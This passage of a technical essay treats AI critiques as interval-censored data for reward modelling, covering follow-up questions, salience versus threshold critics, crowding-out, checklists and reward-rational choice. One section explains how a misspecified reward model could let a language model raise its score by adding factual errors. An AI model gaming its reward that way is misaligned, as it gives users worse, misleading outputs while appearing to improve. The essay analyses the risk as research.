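The first answers give $w_k$, and the second answers give $p_{j \mid k}$. If 70 of 100 people who said "30 to 50 pesos" then choose the upper half, the estimator places 70 per cent of them there. With only the first answers, an analyst would have to divide these people between the halves by an assumed rule. The design needs no assumption about why people chose their intervals, but it does require that respondents pick the part containing their true value, no matter how the researchers split the interval, and that skipping the second question is unrelated to that value.

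Angelov, Ekström and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile regression with interval-censored data in questionnaire-based studies*, extend the method to quantile regression, which estimates how the median or another quantile depends on covariates. They tested it on simulated respondents whose true median was 50 + 12*x*, where the covariate *x* was 1, 2 or 3. The respondent's value lay towards the upper end of the stated interval in about 90 per cent of cases when *x* was 1, but in only half when *x* was 3. A quarter of the respondents gave no second answer. For comparison, they applied an estimator by Shen that assumes independent censoring to the last interval each respondent gave. The table shows the estimated effect of *x*, averaged over 10,000 simulated datasets for each sample size, and the typical (root mean square) error.

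| Respondents | New estimator: average | New estimator: typical error | Shen's estimator: average | Shen's estimator: typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.5 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 9.9 |
| 500 | 12.5 | 4.2 | 14.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 12.2 | 3.1 | 14.1 | 3.8 |
| 1,500 | 12.1 | 2.6 | 14.1 | 3.3 |

The new estimator approaches the true effect of 12 as the sample grows, while Shen's remains about 17 per cent too high. Shen's estimator also used the second answers, so narrower intervals alone did not remove the error.

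The correction does not always reduce the total error. In a setting with two covariates, shorter intervals and 1,000 respondents, the typical error in estimating the first covariate's effect on the median was 5.07 for the new estimator and 5.02 for Shen's. Random error can hide the bias in a small survey. A developer with hundreds of thousands of critiques would have little random error, so most of the total error would be bias.

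### Asking a critic a second question

A developer could adapt this design by responding to "too harsh" with a version of the output that is softer by *d* points and asking, "Would this version still be too harsh?" If the critic says yes, the original exceeded the limit by more than *d*; if no, it exceeded the limit by *d* or less. Either answer provides some of the information about amount that the original remark lacked.

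With a limit of 6 and the usual normal curve, 51 per cent of the outputs called "too harsh" would still be too harsh after softening by one point, and 22 per cent after softening by two. If critics instead reserved "a bit too harsh" for some of the milder cases, as in the earlier example, 68 per cent would still be too harsh after softening by one point. A few hundred follow-up answers would be enough to detect the difference. The developer could also vary *d* at random to estimate the distribution of the excess without assuming a normal curve.

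The question measures the distance between the output and the limit, so it works even if the developer knows neither. This distance is enough to decide how much to soften an output, but not to place outputs from different critics on one scale.

The developer needs to know *d*. This is simple for length, because anyone can cut an answer by 50 words. For harshness, other people would have to rate both versions first. The softer version might also be vaguer or shorter, and the critic's second answer might reflect that change instead of the change in harshness. The first version could also anchor the critic's second answer, as the first bid can in a survey.

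If the developer asked only the critics who complained, it would learn nothing about outputs that critics let pass, for instance because another fault stood out more. It could also ask a random sample of the critics who didn't complain whether the original was too harsh and, if not, whether a harsher version would be. The developer can't ask either group about old critiques if it can no longer reach the people who wrote them.

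### Windows marked by a teacher model

*TACIT-SWITCH* (Lei and Huang, 2026) applied the interval likelihood to bounds chosen by a language model. Its system starts each task with a cheap model and can switch once to a stronger, more expensive one. To learn when to switch, Lei and Huang ran both models separately on training tasks. Whenever the cheap model failed and the strong one succeeded, a third model, the teacher, read both runs and marked the earliest range of steps at which the cheap model was clearly at risk of failing and the task could still be rescued.

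The latent value is a handover threshold on a risk scale. The risk *R(t)* adds up warning signs until step *t*, such as repeated or invalid actions, so it never falls. If the teacher marks steps *a* to *b*, the threshold lies between *R(a − 1)* and *R(b)*, and the record contributes

$$\pi\,\big[F(R(b)) - F(R(a-1))\big]$$

to the likelihood. Here $\pi$ is the probability that the strong model succeeds when it does the whole task, and *F* is a log-normal distribution whose centre depends on features of the task. If both models succeed, the threshold has only a lower bound, the risk at the end of the cheap model's run. If the strong model fails, the contribution is $1 - \pi$.

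The teacher chooses a window after seeing the whole run, so Lei and Huang warn that "the coarsening mechanism need not be ignorable". For example, a teacher might mark narrow windows around obvious blunders and wide ones when a run deteriorates slowly. Lei and Huang therefore use the formula as a working likelihood, a practical way to train the handover rule, without claiming that it describes how the windows arose.

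They also prove a stability theorem. Suppose that at most a share $\rho$ of the *n* records have a wrong window and that the model has *p* parameters. Under regularity conditions, the estimates are, with high probability, within a distance of order

$$\sqrt{p/n} + \rho$$

from their target. More data shrinks the first term but not the second. The target consists of the values that the working likelihood would favour with unlimited correct windows, and a window counts as correct if it contains the threshold. The theorem therefore limits the damage from wrong windows. It does not cover correct windows whose placing depends on the threshold, because these can move the target itself.

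In simulations that followed the fitted model, shifting 20 per cent of one-step windows to a neighbouring step raised the error in the handover score only from 0.0075 to 0.0077. Reversing the strong model's recorded result in 20 per cent of tasks raised it to 0.0208. In a second simulation, with ten-step tasks that did not follow the fitted model, the new rule completed 73.5 per cent of tasks, compared with 62.4 to 66.1 per cent for three other rules at nearly the same cost.

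Lei and Huang also tested the system on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based environment. It solved 159 of 274 tasks, while a rule that always handed over after 16 actions solved 137 at a similar cost. The strong model alone solved 163 at a higher cost.

The interval likelihood may not have been responsible for this success. In a separate comparison with 89 windows, a different timing model solved almost as many tasks when trained only on the single step the teacher recommended (150) as when trained on the full windows (151). Timing information did matter, since shifting all the training windows three actions later reduced the number of solved development tasks from 189 to 168 out of 300.

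The researchers also checked the teacher's judgment by letting the strong model take over at chosen steps. On 75 tasks, the strong model succeeded 52 times when it took over at the recommended step, 56 times when it took over three steps earlier, and 47 times when it took over three steps later. The recommended steps were usable but not clearly the best. The corresponding check for a critique is the follow-up question, which tests whether a softer version satisfies the critic.

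Shifting the bounds and retraining is a less useful check for critiques than in ALFWorld, where it works because the warning signs come from the recorded actions. A developer could likewise move every length limit by 50 words and see which version best predicts new complaints. But if harshness has no measured scale, shifting its bounds doesn't change the predictions.

### When the learner's own outputs set the bounds

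An AI system that learns from critiques also influences which critiques it receives. *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring* (Chen, Huang and Liu, 2026) studies a similar problem in cloud computing, where an operator decides how much computing capacity to provide in each period. The operator sees the exact demand if it stays within capacity, but otherwise learns only that demand exceeded capacity.

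They prove that a naive learner will provide too little. Let *D* be demand, *A* the current capacity, and $\rho$ now the weight on new data. A learner that combines complete historical data with only the new demands it can fully observe aims for

$$(1-\rho)\,E[D] + \rho\,E[D \mid D \le A]$$

This estimate is below the true average if demand sometimes exceeds capacity. Suppose demand is uniform between 0 and 1, $\rho$ is one half, and capacity starts at the true average of 0.5. If the operator always adopts the new estimate, capacity falls to 0.375, then to 0.344, and settles at one third, where demand exceeds capacity two thirds of the time.

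The paper argues that Tobit regression cannot handle this feedback loop, because the learner's decisions determine what gets censored. But the drift in its proof comes from leaving out the shortages. The operator sets capacity using past data, before the new demand arrives. Given those data, capacity carries no further information about the new demand, so an interval likelihood that includes the shortages is still valid if the demand model is right. The paper's remedy uses the truncated-normal mean to estimate how far demand exceeded capacity, and penalises repeated shortages more heavily. On records from Alibaba's AI services, it reduced service degradation by up to 50 per cent compared with other methods.

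The same reasoning applies to an assistant that adjusts to each user, provided the analyst keeps the whole history. Suppose users' limits on answer length have a mean of 350 words and a standard deviation of 100. Everyone first receives a 350-word answer. The half who call it too long get 250 words next, and the others get 450. Users call 32 per cent of the 250-word answers too long, and 68 per cent of the 450-word answers. An analyst who looks only at these second answers, and treats their lengths as unrelated to the users' limits, will estimate a standard deviation of 210 words instead of 100.

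Using both answers solves the problem. Together they place each user's limit below 250 words, between 250 and 350, between 350 and 450, or above 450, and the shares of 16, 34, 34 and 16 per cent give the correct standard deviation. Jaeger describes the same situation in medicine, where doctors perform a second test only if the first is positive. The missing results cause no bias because the decision to test again depended only on the first result, which the analyst can see. If the assistant also adjusted the length of its responses to the tone of a user's messages, the analyst would need a record of that tone.

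Even with complete records, a cautious learner may collect very little information. If the assistant writes only 150-word answers, about 2 per cent of users will find them too long, and the developer will learn only that the other users' limits are above 150. If the standard deviation is known, estimating the average limit would take about 5 times as many responses as with 350-word answers. With 50-word answers, it would take about 44 times as many. The developer can avoid this by occasionally sending longer answers, though these will annoy some users.

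## Salience and the meaning of silence

In the essay example, 62 per cent of critiques contain no remark about harshness, so the interpretation of most of the data depends on the fifth premise, that silence means "within the limits". The premise is plausible if critics check every attribute against a limit, but much less so if they write about whatever catches their attention.

### Threshold critics and salience critics

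A threshold critic remarks on every attribute that lies beyond its limit, while a salience critic remarks only on what stands out most. Both say "too harsh" more often as outputs get harsher, so an analyst who looks only at harshness cannot tell them apart. They differ when an output is too harsh but has a second, more noticeable fault, because the threshold critic mentions both faults and the salience critic mentions only the second.

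Let the gap $g_k$ be the distance by which attribute *k* exceeds its limit. If a threshold critic's judgments of harshness vary randomly with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$P(\text{"too harsh"}) = \Phi\left(\frac{g_{\text{harsh}}}{\sigma}\right)$$

No other attribute appears in this formula. Now take a salience critic who makes exactly one remark and chooses it by softmax, a rule that gives each possible remark a probability proportional to the exponential of its gap:

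$$P(\text{"too harsh"}) = \frac{e^{g_{\text{harsh}}}}{\sum_k e^{g_k}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula extended to any number of options, with gaps in place of rewards. A larger gap on any other attribute increases the denominator and makes "too harsh" less likely.

A crowding-out test compares how often critics call an output "too harsh" before and after it gains a second, larger fault, with its harshness unchanged. The frequency should stay the same if critics respond to limits and fall if they respond to salience.

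Suppose an output has a harshness of 7, one point above the limit, and the critic can remark only on harshness or factual accuracy. The accuracy gap is 0 if the output contains no error and 3 if it contains a serious one.

| Factual error | Harshness gap | Accuracy gap | "Too harsh", threshold critic | "Too harsh", salience critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| serious | 1 | 3 | 73% | 12% |

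The threshold critic's $\sigma$ is set here so that both critics start at 73 per cent.

### How a reward model comes to favour errors

An analyst who fits a probit to the salience critic's remarks and reads silence as "within the limits" will misjudge the second output. A 73 per cent share of "too harsh" puts the first output 0.62 standard deviations above the limit, and a 12 per cent share puts the second 1.18 below it. The second output, which contains the error, therefore appears about 1.8 standard deviations gentler than the first, although the two are equally harsh.

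If one standard deviation is 2 points, the estimates are 7.2 and 3.6. With an ideal point of 4 and the earlier squared penalty, the harshness term of the reward is −10.4 for the accurate output and −0.1 for the one with the error. Adding the error therefore raises this term by 10.3 points, even though it makes the output worse.

The total reward would still favour the accurate output if the analyst deducted more than 10.3 points for the error. But the censoring treatment keeps only remarks that fit a scale. If the scales cover only tone and length, a complaint about a false date yields no bound, and its only effect on the data is the absence of a "too harsh" remark. The reward model then learns that outputs with factual errors tend to be gentle. A language model trained against it can raise its score by making mistakes, which may be easier than softening its tone while remaining useful.

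Counting complaints would not reveal the problem either, because this critic makes one remark about each output no matter how many faults it has. Treating silence as missing would remove the false evidence of gentleness, but it would also discard most of the data.

### Crowding-out in visual search

To run the test, a developer could take a set of essay comments, insert a serious factual error into a copy of each, and show each critic one version at random. A separate group would rate the harshness of both versions to check that the error had not changed the tone.

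Psychologists have tested a close analogue with pictures. Radiologists have known since the 1960s that finding one abnormality in an image makes people more likely to miss another. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, reproduced this with faint faces hidden in photographs of forests. Some scenes contained a conspicuous face, some a barely visible one, and some both. All three versions came from the same picture, so the barely visible face was physically identical whether or not the conspicuous one was present.

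Sixty people found the barely visible face 58.3 per cent of the time when it was alone and 48.1 per cent of the time when the conspicuous face was also present. Among 18 radiologists, the rates were 68.5 and 50.0 per cent. The rates fell partly because people stopped searching early. When the 60 missed the barely visible face, they had searched for 16.5 seconds if it was the only face and 12.8 seconds if they had already found the conspicuous one. Those who tended to stop sooner after finding a first face also had a larger drop in their detection rate.

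These drops are much smaller than the fall from 73 to 12 per cent in the softmax example. In a probit model, they would correspond to shifts of about a quarter of a standard deviation for the general sample and half of one for the radiologists. The participants were told to report every face, whereas the softmax critic stops after one remark. Critics who write a sentence or two are probably in between. A developer would need about 370 critics for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop from 58 to 48 per cent.

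Finding one fault may also make critics miss others, even if they don't stop early. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues review evidence in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (2021) that people who have found one target look for similar ones, and that processing the first target uses up attention and working memory. In a simulated baggage search, people missed fewer second items when the two items were alike. If critics behave the same way, one who noticed a factual error would be more likely to leave out "too harsh" than one who noticed another fault of tone. The softmax formula cannot represent this because it includes the size of each gap but not the similarity between faults.

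### What open-ended survey answers leave out

Searching for faces tests what people notice, but critics must also decide what is worth writing down. Survey researchers have studied that decision for decades, because answers to open-ended questions also cover a few topics and omit the rest.

One worry was that answers to open-ended questions measure how articulate people are. *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?* (Geer, 1988) found that almost everyone answers such questions, and that the few who don't seem to lack interest in the particular question rather than the ability to answer it. A later experiment, *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (Geer, 1991), concluded that open-ended comments do, on balance, reflect people's important concerns.

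Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, disputes that reading for the best-known open question in American polling, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" An issue can be important without being a problem. In Wlezien's model, a person names the issue with the largest product of two quantities:

$$\text{answer} = \arg\max_j \,(\text{importance}_j \times \text{problem}_j)$$

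The second quantity is the distance between what the person wants and what they get. In a critique, importance corresponds to an attribute's weight in the reward, and the distance corresponds to the gap. The formula implies that an issue can disappear from the answers just because another issue has become worse.

Wlezien tested this with yearly Gallup data for 1973 to 2000, measuring economic conditions with an index of leading indicators and national security conditions with Americans' net dislike of Russia. When the economy weakened, more people named economic problems, and mentions of defence and other issues together fell by almost as much. The two measures explained about 68 per cent of the variation in mentions of problems that were neither economic nor foreign. This is the crowding-out that the salience account predicts. The poll question makes crowding-out likely because it asks for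 a single problem, and 28 years of data is a small sample. But the polls did count additional problems when people named them, and the total number of mentions did not change with the economy.

Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, compared British answers about the "most important problem" with answers about the "most important issue" and found them very similar. Both sets of answers mostly tracked how bad things were.

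The censoring treatment needs remarks to follow the gap, and mentions of a problem do rise when it gets worse. Geer's results also support taking remarks seriously. But neither finding supports the fifth premise, because an issue that goes unmentioned may still matter and may still be a problem. WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits* describes recent American polls in which inflation was the most frequent answer, yet only 6.1 to 7.5 per cent of respondents named it. Reading silence as satisfaction would imply that more than nine in ten Americans were content with prices.

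The wording of a question also changes what people omit. In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned respondents to different versions of a question. When asked about the most important problem facing the country today, 49 per cent named the economy or unemployment and 1 per cent named global warming or the environment. When asked which problem would become the world's most serious if people did nothing about it, 10 per cent named the economy and 25 per cent named the environment. Labelling a feedback box "What went wrong?" rather than "How could this be better?" could likewise lead people to omit different things, even for the same output and the same limits.

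When people mention a concern less often, they may also be less concerned about it. Some psychologists argue that people have a "finite pool of worry", so a new threat reduces concern about old ones. Evidence from the COVID-19 pandemic is conflicting. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 people before and during the pandemic and found little sign that their concern about climate change had fallen. By contrast, *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* reports that people saw air pollution as less of a health risk during the pandemic, though it compared different samples and the survey had moved from face-to-face interviews to the internet.

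The same ambiguity would affect a crowding-out test. A critic who stops saying "too harsh" when an output contains an error may still find it too harsh, or may mind the tone less. Asking some critics whether the output was too harsh, after they have written their critique, would help to distinguish the two. The probit's estimate is wrong either way, because the output's harshness has not changed.

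### Attributes missing from reviews

Online reviews resemble critiques more closely than polls do, because a diner may praise the food and say nothing about the service or the price. Language models can extract what reviewers say. *From Reviews to Actionable Insights* (2025) applied them to 20,000 Yelp reviews of Starbucks stores and found that they agreed closely with human coders on a random subset. This leaves open how to interpret reviewers' silence about the attributes they skip.

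Chakraborty, Kim and Sudhir (2022), in *Attribute sentiment scoring with online text reviews*, tried to fill these gaps for restaurants on Yelp. They first trained a neural network to identify the attribute and sentiment in each phrase. The algorithm treats a phrase such as "my wallet hurts" as a remark about price and scores each sentiment from one to five (Malina, 2022, *Breaking Down Online Reviews with Ishita Chakraborty*). A simple average of these scores would represent only the people who chose to mention the attribute.

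To correct for this, Chakraborty and colleagues built a statistical model of how different kinds of reviewer rate restaurants and used it to estimate the missing scores. The model separates reviewers into those who seek status, those who want to help others or have a voice, and those who need to vent or praise. They found that people write to inform and to vent or praise, and do not choose which attributes to mention according to their importance. Their estimates were better than those from other common methods, and the correction changed restaurants' attribute ratings enough to matter to managers. In the first version of the paper, from 2019, they reported especially large changes for attributes that reviewers often skip.

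This is direct evidence against a single rule for silence. Silence about the service may mean it was fine if someone writes only to vent, but may mean it wasn't if they write only to praise. Reading both silences as "within the limits" would be right on average only by luck.

An overall rating can help separate these cases. Suppose a critic gives the essay assistant's comments two stars out of five and complains only about a small formatting fault. If other critics deduct half a star for that fault, this critic probably deducted the rest for something unmentioned. A developer can't tell from the rating whether that was harshness or some other attribute, but the rating makes it less likely that everything else was within the critic's limits. A developer who has only the text of old critiques can't make this inference.

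### Remarks are more reliable than silence

Even experts who are paid to mark every fault miss many of them. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators mark the errors in machine translations of news articles, and later had them revise the marks without telling them who had made each set. The table shows what happened to each set of marks, as a percentage of the original number.

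| Original marks by | Language pair | Kept unchanged | Changed | Deleted | New marks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same translator | Chinese to English | 81% | 8% | 11% | 30% |
| the same translator | English to German | 83% | 6% | 10% | 41% |
| another translator | Chinese to English | 62% | 13% | 25% | 59% |
| another translator | English to German | 67% | 12% | 21% | 55% |

When translators reviewed their own error marks, they kept or only adjusted about nine tenths of them. But the first pass had missed between a quarter and a third of the errors that the same translator had marked by the end. A user who types one sentence about an output will presumably miss or omit far more.

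Omissions do limited harm if they are random. Suppose essay critics mention 70 per cent of crossed limits, regardless of how far each limit is crossed or what else is wrong. The share of "too harsh" then falls from 31 to 22 per cent and the share of "too soft" from 7 to 5 per cent. An analyst who reads every silence as "within the limits" will estimate a mean harshness of 4.7 and a standard deviation of 1.6, when the true values are 5 and 2. The error would be the same for all outputs of the same harshness, so the ranking of outputs would mostly stay the same. Crowding-out is worse because it shifts the ranking in favour of outputs with other serious faults.

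Critics also make remarks when no limit has been crossed. The softmax critic must always produce a critique, so 27 per cent of its critiques are still about accuracy when the essay comments contain no error. Annotators who must write a critique for every output are in a similar position. Wlezien makes the same point about national problems: "Give us peace and we need to look elsewhere". Even people who are free to report nothing sometimes report things that aren't there. Hollingworth and colleagues recorded a false report in 6.4 per cent of trials with forest scenes that contained no hidden face.

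False complaints are a minor problem at first but become a major one as the assistant improves. Suppose critics say "too harsh" about 5 per cent of outputs that are within their limits. If harshness has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, about 9 per cent of all "too harsh" remarks are false. If training lowers the mean to the ideal point of 4 and the standard deviation to 1, only 2 per cent of outputs exceed the upper limit, and about two thirds of the "too harsh" remarks are false. A developer who kept acting on these remarks would make the assistant milder than the critics' ideal.

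Giving critics a draft critique to correct could lead to more false remarks. When Riley and colleagues planted false error marks among those that translators were reviewing, the translators left 13 per cent of the false marks unchanged in one language pair and 25 per cent in the other. The rate varied widely between translators, and one kept 79 per cent.

### Using direction without silence

A defender of the censoring treatment can drop the fifth premise and still use the remarks. On this view, the analyst should ignore critiques that don't mention harshness and, for the rest, record only whether the critic wrote "too harsh" or "too soft".

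The salience model gives this reply some support. Let an output have harshness *h*, with the usual limits of 2 and 6. The gap for "too harsh" is *h* − 6 and the gap for "too soft" is 2 − *h*, so the ratio of the two probabilities is

$$\frac{P(\text{"too harsh"})}{P(\text{"too soft"})} = \frac{e^{h-6}}{e^{2-h}} = e^{2(h-4)}$$

The denominator of the softmax formula has cancelled, and the accuracy gap with it. A factual error makes both remarks rarer but leaves their ratio unchanged, so the direction survives even though silence has become uninformative. (The ratio shows on which side of 4, the midpoint of the two limits, the output lies. It does not show whether the output is above 6, because a salience critic sometimes says "too harsh" about an output within the limits.)

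The direction of the remarks contains much less information than their frequency did. An output at 7 would receive about 400 "too harsh" remarks for every "too soft" one, and an output at 9 about 22,000. No realistic sample could distinguish these ratios, so the remarks would show that both outputs should be milder but not which is worse. The sample is also smaller, because the error in the earlier example displaces about 84 per cent of the "too harsh" remarks.

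The cancellation also requires critics to be alike. Suppose half of them find an output 2 points too harsh and the other half find it 1 point too soft, and each critic chooses between that complaint and a remark about accuracy. If the output has no error, 55 per cent of the remarks about tone are "too harsh". If an error creates an accuracy gap of 3, 69 per cent are, because the critics with the smaller complaint are more likely to drop it. The error then makes the output look harsher instead of gentler. A likelihood that models each critic's choice of remark could allow for such differences, and might also recover some information from the silences.

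A critique's direction alone may still be enough for some purposes. In the PRISM data, for example, a participant's requests for shorter outputs gave some indication of their lasting preference about length.

### What attribute checklists gain and distort

Researchers can also avoid having to interpret silence by giving raters a checklist that covers every attribute in turn, as just-about-right scales do for food. A large fault then no longer keeps a small one out of the record.

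The results for AI outputs are mixed. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark each of ten possible errors, including repetition, irrelevance and factual mistakes, as present or absent. A different group rated the overall quality of the same outputs. The overall ratings depended heavily on whether the model had refused to answer and only weakly on factual errors. Neither group's answers could have shown this alone, and free-text critiques would have shown it only if critics reliably mentioned the errors they saw.

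But ticking a box does not guarantee an independent judgment of that attribute. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an output that the same model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers correctly marked these outputs as irrelevant. They also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the prompt. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression first and then find errors to match it.

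This halo effect works in the opposite direction to crowding-out. A large fault can make critics mention other faults less often in free text, but tick more boxes on a checklist. A developer who switches from critiques to checklists could therefore replace a reward model that underestimates the faults in bad outputs with one that overestimates them. Combining the two kinds of data without recording the format would mix both errors.

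An unticked error box can also mislead, because the annotator may have missed the error. In one study, researchers instructed models to answer either cautiously or assertively, then compared crowdworkers' marks with their own careful checks of 300 examples for each type of error. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in both kinds of output, but missed more in the assertive ones. A reward model trained on their marks would overestimate the accuracy of assertive outputs.

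The list also limits what a developer can learn. *Eliciting People's First-Order Concerns*, which discusses surveys on taxation, warns that fixed options may prompt answers people would not have thought of and may omit options that matter. A critic who had no objection to an output's tone may form one on reading "Was it too harsh?" A critic whose complaint was vagueness may find no box for it and tick "too harsh" instead. Ticks also do not show which fault bothered the critic most, while free text sometimes does.

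A developer can get some of the benefits of both formats by asking for free text first and then giving the checklist to a random share of critics. If 200 critics who wrote nothing about harshness answer the checklist and 40 of them tick "too harsh", then about 20 per cent of the critics who said nothing had an objection, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. If the figure is 10 per cent for accurate outputs and 40 per cent for outputs with a serious error, silence means something different in each group. The halo effect could produce part of that difference, so the developer would also need outputs that contain an inserted error and that other people have already rated for harshness.

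## Modelling a critique as a choice among possible remarks

If critics write about whatever stands out, no fixed rule for interpreting silence works. An analyst can instead model the choice of remark by listing everything the critic could have written, including nothing, and giving each option a probability that depends on the reward. The critic's choice is then evidence about every attribute on the list, even those the critic didn't mention.

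### Reward-rational choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a general formula for this. They treat all human feedback as a choice that approximately maximises reward. The analyst first specifies the choice set $\mathcal{C}$, which contains everything the person could have done. A sentence or a button press has no reward of its own, so the analyst also needs a grounding function $\psi$, which translates each option into behaviour of the AI system. The probability that the person chooses option *c* is then

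$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how consistently the person picks better options. If $\beta$ is 0, the choice is random. If the choice set contains just two outputs and $\beta$ is 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

Switching off a robot is a simple example. The person can press the button, which stands for stopping on the spot, or do nothing, which stands for the path the robot was about to take. A press is therefore evidence that stopping has a higher reward than continuing.

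For critiques, "too harsh" can stand for a softer version of the output, "this date is wrong" for a corrected version, and silence for the output as it is. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by the term for silence gives

$$P(\text{remark } k) = \frac{e^{\beta \Delta_k}}{1 + \sum_j e^{\beta \Delta_j}}$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the reward gained by acting on remark *k*. Silence gains nothing, so its weight is 1.

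This is the softmax critic again, with gains in reward instead of gaps. The critic has a tolerance limit once writing a remark takes effort. With the ideal point of 4 and the squared penalty, moving an output from a harshness of 6 to the ideal gains 4 points. If the effort of writing a remark is equivalent to losing 4 points, the critic is equally likely to write "too harsh" or stay silent at 6. The limit is the harshness at which a complaint becomes worth the effort, so a longer feedback form could raise it without any change in the critic's taste.

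If different pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, their probabilities multiply, and one reward model can learn from critiques and comparisons together. Jeon and colleagues also point out that when people can give several kinds of feedback, the kind they pick reveals something too. They call this pick a meta-choice. A user who types an explanation when a thumbs-down button was available has made one. Researchers still use the framework, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), for example, specifies choice sets for ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations.

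### How much silence reveals

The salience critic in the earlier example had to write something. Suppose the critic can now also say nothing, with weight 1, and can comment on accuracy only if the output contains an error. The analyst reads a critique that does not mention harshness and wants to know whether the harshness gap is 1 or 0.

| Competing fault | Probability of no mention if the gap is 1 | Probability of no mention if the gap is 0 | Likelihood ratio |
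|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.54 |
| error with a gap of 3 | 0.886 | 0.955 | 0.93 |

The first row comes from $1/(1+e)$ and $1/(1+1)$. The second row adds $e^3$ to the numerator and denominator of each fraction. A ratio of 1 would mean silence is uninformative. Starting from even odds, an analyst would put the probability of a gap of 1 after a silence at 35 per cent in the first case and 48 per cent in the second.

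The difference grows quickly with the number of critiques. If ten critics independently fail to mention harshness, a gap of 0 becomes about 490 times as likely as a gap of 1 when no other remark competes with harshness, but only about twice as likely when there is also a serious error to mention. The threshold model would use the larger figure in both cases.

By contrast, a competing fault makes the remark "too harsh" more informative. If there is no error, the remark is 1.5 times as likely with a tone gap of 1 as with a gap of 0. A serious error raises that ratio to 2.5, because a critic who brings up tone despite the error probably minds the tone a lot. To use any of this, the analyst must know or estimate the competing gaps.

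These figures also depend on the critic making at most one remark. Suppose the critic instead keeps choosing from the remaining options until they choose "say nothing more". If the gap is 1, the critic then mentions harshness 73 per cent of the time, with or without the error, because this depends only on whether they choose "too harsh" before "say nothing more". The likelihood ratio for silence returns to 0.54. How informative silence is therefore depends on when critics stop writing, which the text of a critique does not show.

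### Critics who try to be informative

Linguists have a similar model of how people choose their words, the rational speech acts framework. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, describe it in three steps. Let *w* be what the speaker knows and *u* what the speaker says:

$$L_0(w \mid u) \propto [u \text{ is true of } w]\,P(w)$$

$$S(u \mid w) \propto e^{\beta\, U(u,w)}, \qquad U(u,w) = \log L_0(w \mid u)$$

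$$L_1(w \mid u) \propto S(u \mid w)\,P(w)$$

The literal listener $L_0$ rules out whatever the words contradict. (The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 if not.) The speaker $S$ prefers words that would lead this listener to the truth. The pragmatic listener $L_1$ then infers from the words what the speaker knew. Jeon and colleagues show that treating language as a reward-rational choice leads to the same model.

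Suppose an output is either slightly or far above the limit, with equal probability, and the critic can write "too harsh" or "far too harsh". A literal listener who reads "too harsh" still gives each case probability 1/2, because the phrase is true in both. With $\beta$ equal to 1, a critic whose output is far above the limit writes "too harsh" only a third of the time. A critic whose output is slightly above the limit always writes it. A pragmatic listener who reads "too harsh" therefore gives the slight excess probability 3/4. The assumption of independent censoring fails when critics choose how precise to be, but an analyst who knows which phrases the critic considered can use this calculation to correct for that choice.

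Sumers and colleagues replaced informativeness with usefulness, so that their speaker picks the words that earn the listener the most reward. They tested the model on 99 people who advised tourists about picking mushrooms. Participants could tell a tourist which mushroom to take or describe the value of one feature, such as spots. Each tourist visited one patch of mushrooms that the participant could see and up to three that the participant could not. With *H* patches in total, the usefulness of a message is

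$$U = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right) U_{\text{future}}$$

People mostly gave instructions when there was one patch and descriptions when there were more. A listener that took their messages literally would have earned an average reward of 0.79 on future patches. A pragmatic listener that estimated *H* along with the preferences earned 0.94, while listeners that assumed a fixed *H* of 1 or 4 did worse. A critic who writes "too long" may likewise want to fix one output or to state a lasting preference, and the PRISM data could not show which. The result suggests estimating which one the critic means instead of assuming it.

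Unmentioned attributes are harder to interpret. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people to compare two mushrooms and describe the features that mattered. They treated every other feature as irrelevant to that choice and created new comparisons by swapping its values between the two mushrooms. If a person mentions two of six features, one answer yields up to 15 extra comparisons. Combined with questions about each feature, this method needed fewer examples than ordinary comparisons to learn accurate rewards, both in simulations and with 36 participants. The advantage was largest when only one feature mattered.

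But Peng and colleagues had told the participants exactly how much each feature was worth and then asked them which ones were important. Someone who volunteers a critique hasn't been asked that. If a critic complains only about a factual error, the same procedure would create comparisons in which tone makes no difference, and the reward model would learn to ignore it.

### Comparative language feedback for robots

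In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on one-sided remarks and on the choice between them. The outputs being critiqued are trajectories, meaning a robot's movements from start to finish, and the remarks are short sentences such as "move farther from the stove".

The system first learns a shared embedding, which represents trajectories and sentences as lists of numbers in the same space. Its training data are pairs of trajectories, A and B, with a sentence *l* that describes a difference between them. The sentence does not have to describe an improvement. If $\phi$ is the embedding of a trajectory and $\psi_l$ is now the embedding of the sentence, the loss is

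$$-\log \sigma\big(\psi_l^\top(\phi_B - \phi_A)\big)$$

Minimising it makes the step from A to B point in the same direction as the sentence. On test data from two simulated environments, the directions agreed for 85 and 83 per cent of examples.

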